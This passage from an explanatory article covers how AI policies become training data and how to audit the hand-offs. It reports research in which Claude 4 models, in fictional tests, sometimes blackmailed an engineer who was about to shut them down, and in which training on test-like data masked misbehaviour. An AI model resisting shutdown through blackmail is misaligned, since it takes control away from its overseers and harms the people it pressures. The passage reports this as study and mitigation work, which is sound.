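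Datla and colleagues describe the match with human work as close. That description fits the system's ability to find the passages better than it fits what the system wrote about them, although different wording probably accounts for some of the low similarity. In a separate comparison, the newer GPT-5-mini covered 93 percent of the passages with a similarity of 0.36, and current models are stronger still. However, rules can easily be lost in a later step. With GPT-5-mini, a filter that merged duplicate rules reduced coverage from 94 to 89 percent, so a company that used such a system on its own policy would want to read what the filter had removed.

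### Who is still in between?

*PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025), a method for training filters that check a chatbot's responses, comes close to removing the labelers. It started with 17 written rules on subjects such as medical advice and respect for vegans. For each rule, models wrote instructions for generating test questions, then the questions, then responses that followed or broke the rule. Other models used a rubric to score the responses from 1 to 5, and the filter learned to predict those scores. In tests, the filter's scores agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another (0.624 against 0.630 on a common measure of agreement).

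Fatehkia and colleagues describe this as training "without manual annotation", which is true of the labels, but people checked that the generated instructions fitted the rules, and the rubrics were reviewed against the policy. The researchers also needed human labels to measure how well the filter worked. And they made at least one small policy decision, which was to count a response as fully compliant if a scoring model marked the rule as irrelevant to it. That makes sense when the vegan rule is applied to a question about algebra. But if the scoring model wrongly marked the rule as irrelevant to a joke about leather shoes, the filter would learn that the joke was fine.

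Rule-based rewards needed similar help. Mu and colleagues wrote the statements and rankings, labeled 518 responses themselves, and used those labels to adjust the grader's prompts by hand. They also had to choose a grader, and accuracy in judging the statements ranged from 44 percent for the smallest model they tried to 94 percent for the largest.

Their choice of training prompts also changed the result. At first, the method did poorly on the style of refusals in conversations about self-harm, where the policy called for empathy. The training set had about a quarter as many of these conversations as permitted requests, and the researchers improved the style by adding more until the numbers were about equal. The rules stayed the same, so someone reading only the policy and the rules would not have known why the model's tone had changed.

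These methods replace the vendor, the team lead and often the labeler with a few researchers and a model. This makes the hand-offs easier to audit. A prompt has one written version, and a policy author can run it on 200 test cases in a few minutes, compare the answers with their own, change a sentence and run it again. Doing the same with a vendor would take days or weeks, and the labelers would remember the cases from the previous round.

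If a single model does all the grading, one misreading affects every label, and there is no disagreement among labelers that can reveal a vague sentence. A company could recover some of that disagreement by using models from different developers and having the policy author review the cases on which they differ. Models trained on much the same text may still share a mistake.

### When good data doesn't produce good behavior

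Kutasov and colleagues found that a model can learn surprisingly little from examples that all show the right choice. They were trying to correct a fault in Claude 4. To achieve a goal in fictional tests, the model sometimes did something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across three such tests.

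First, they trained the model on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests, after another model had checked that the assistant behaved properly in every one. The rate fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within the rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In these examples, the assistant still made the right choice each time, but it now tended to explain the ethical reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

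An audit that compared only the choices in the two sets with the policy author's would have found no difference between the sets. It is debatable whether the first set was faithful to the policy, because it recorded what Claude should do but often left out why, and Anthropic's constitution is largely about why. The data arguably already lacked part of the author's intent. Ordinary preference labels have the same gap because they don't record reasons. An audit of a policy that depends on reasons should therefore check the explanations as well as the choices.

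The best results came from examples that were less like the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Claude drafted a response, compared it with the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote it. A model trained on this data misbehaved in about 1 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent when the researchers left out the rewriting step. In this case, restating the policy once more made the data much better. People still designed the process, though, and they chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in such tests.

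Kutasov and colleagues trace the original fault mainly to cases missing from the training data. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model use tools and act on its own. This could have happened without any intermediary distorting a rule. The people who assembled the training data had relied on a mix that worked for chatbots, but the model was by then being used for a different kind of work.

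Training on examples close to the tests also made the tests less informative, because it lowered the measured rate of misbehavior without improving the model's results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

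The newer methods haven't solved the problem either. Models trained on documents about the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. Their experiments covered a limited range of misbehavior, mostly in smaller models, and they write that "it remains to be seen" whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

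A policy author can tell a faulty hand-off from poor generalization by judging a sample of the labels and the trained model's responses to new requests of familiar and unfamiliar kinds. Suppose the author agrees with 95 percent of the labels, 94 percent of the responses to familiar requests and 70 percent of the responses to unfamiliar ones. Rewriting the guideline for the existing cases would then help little, but adding more varied cases, or examples that include the reasons, might help more. If the author agreed with only 75 percent of the labels, the company should look at the hand-offs first.
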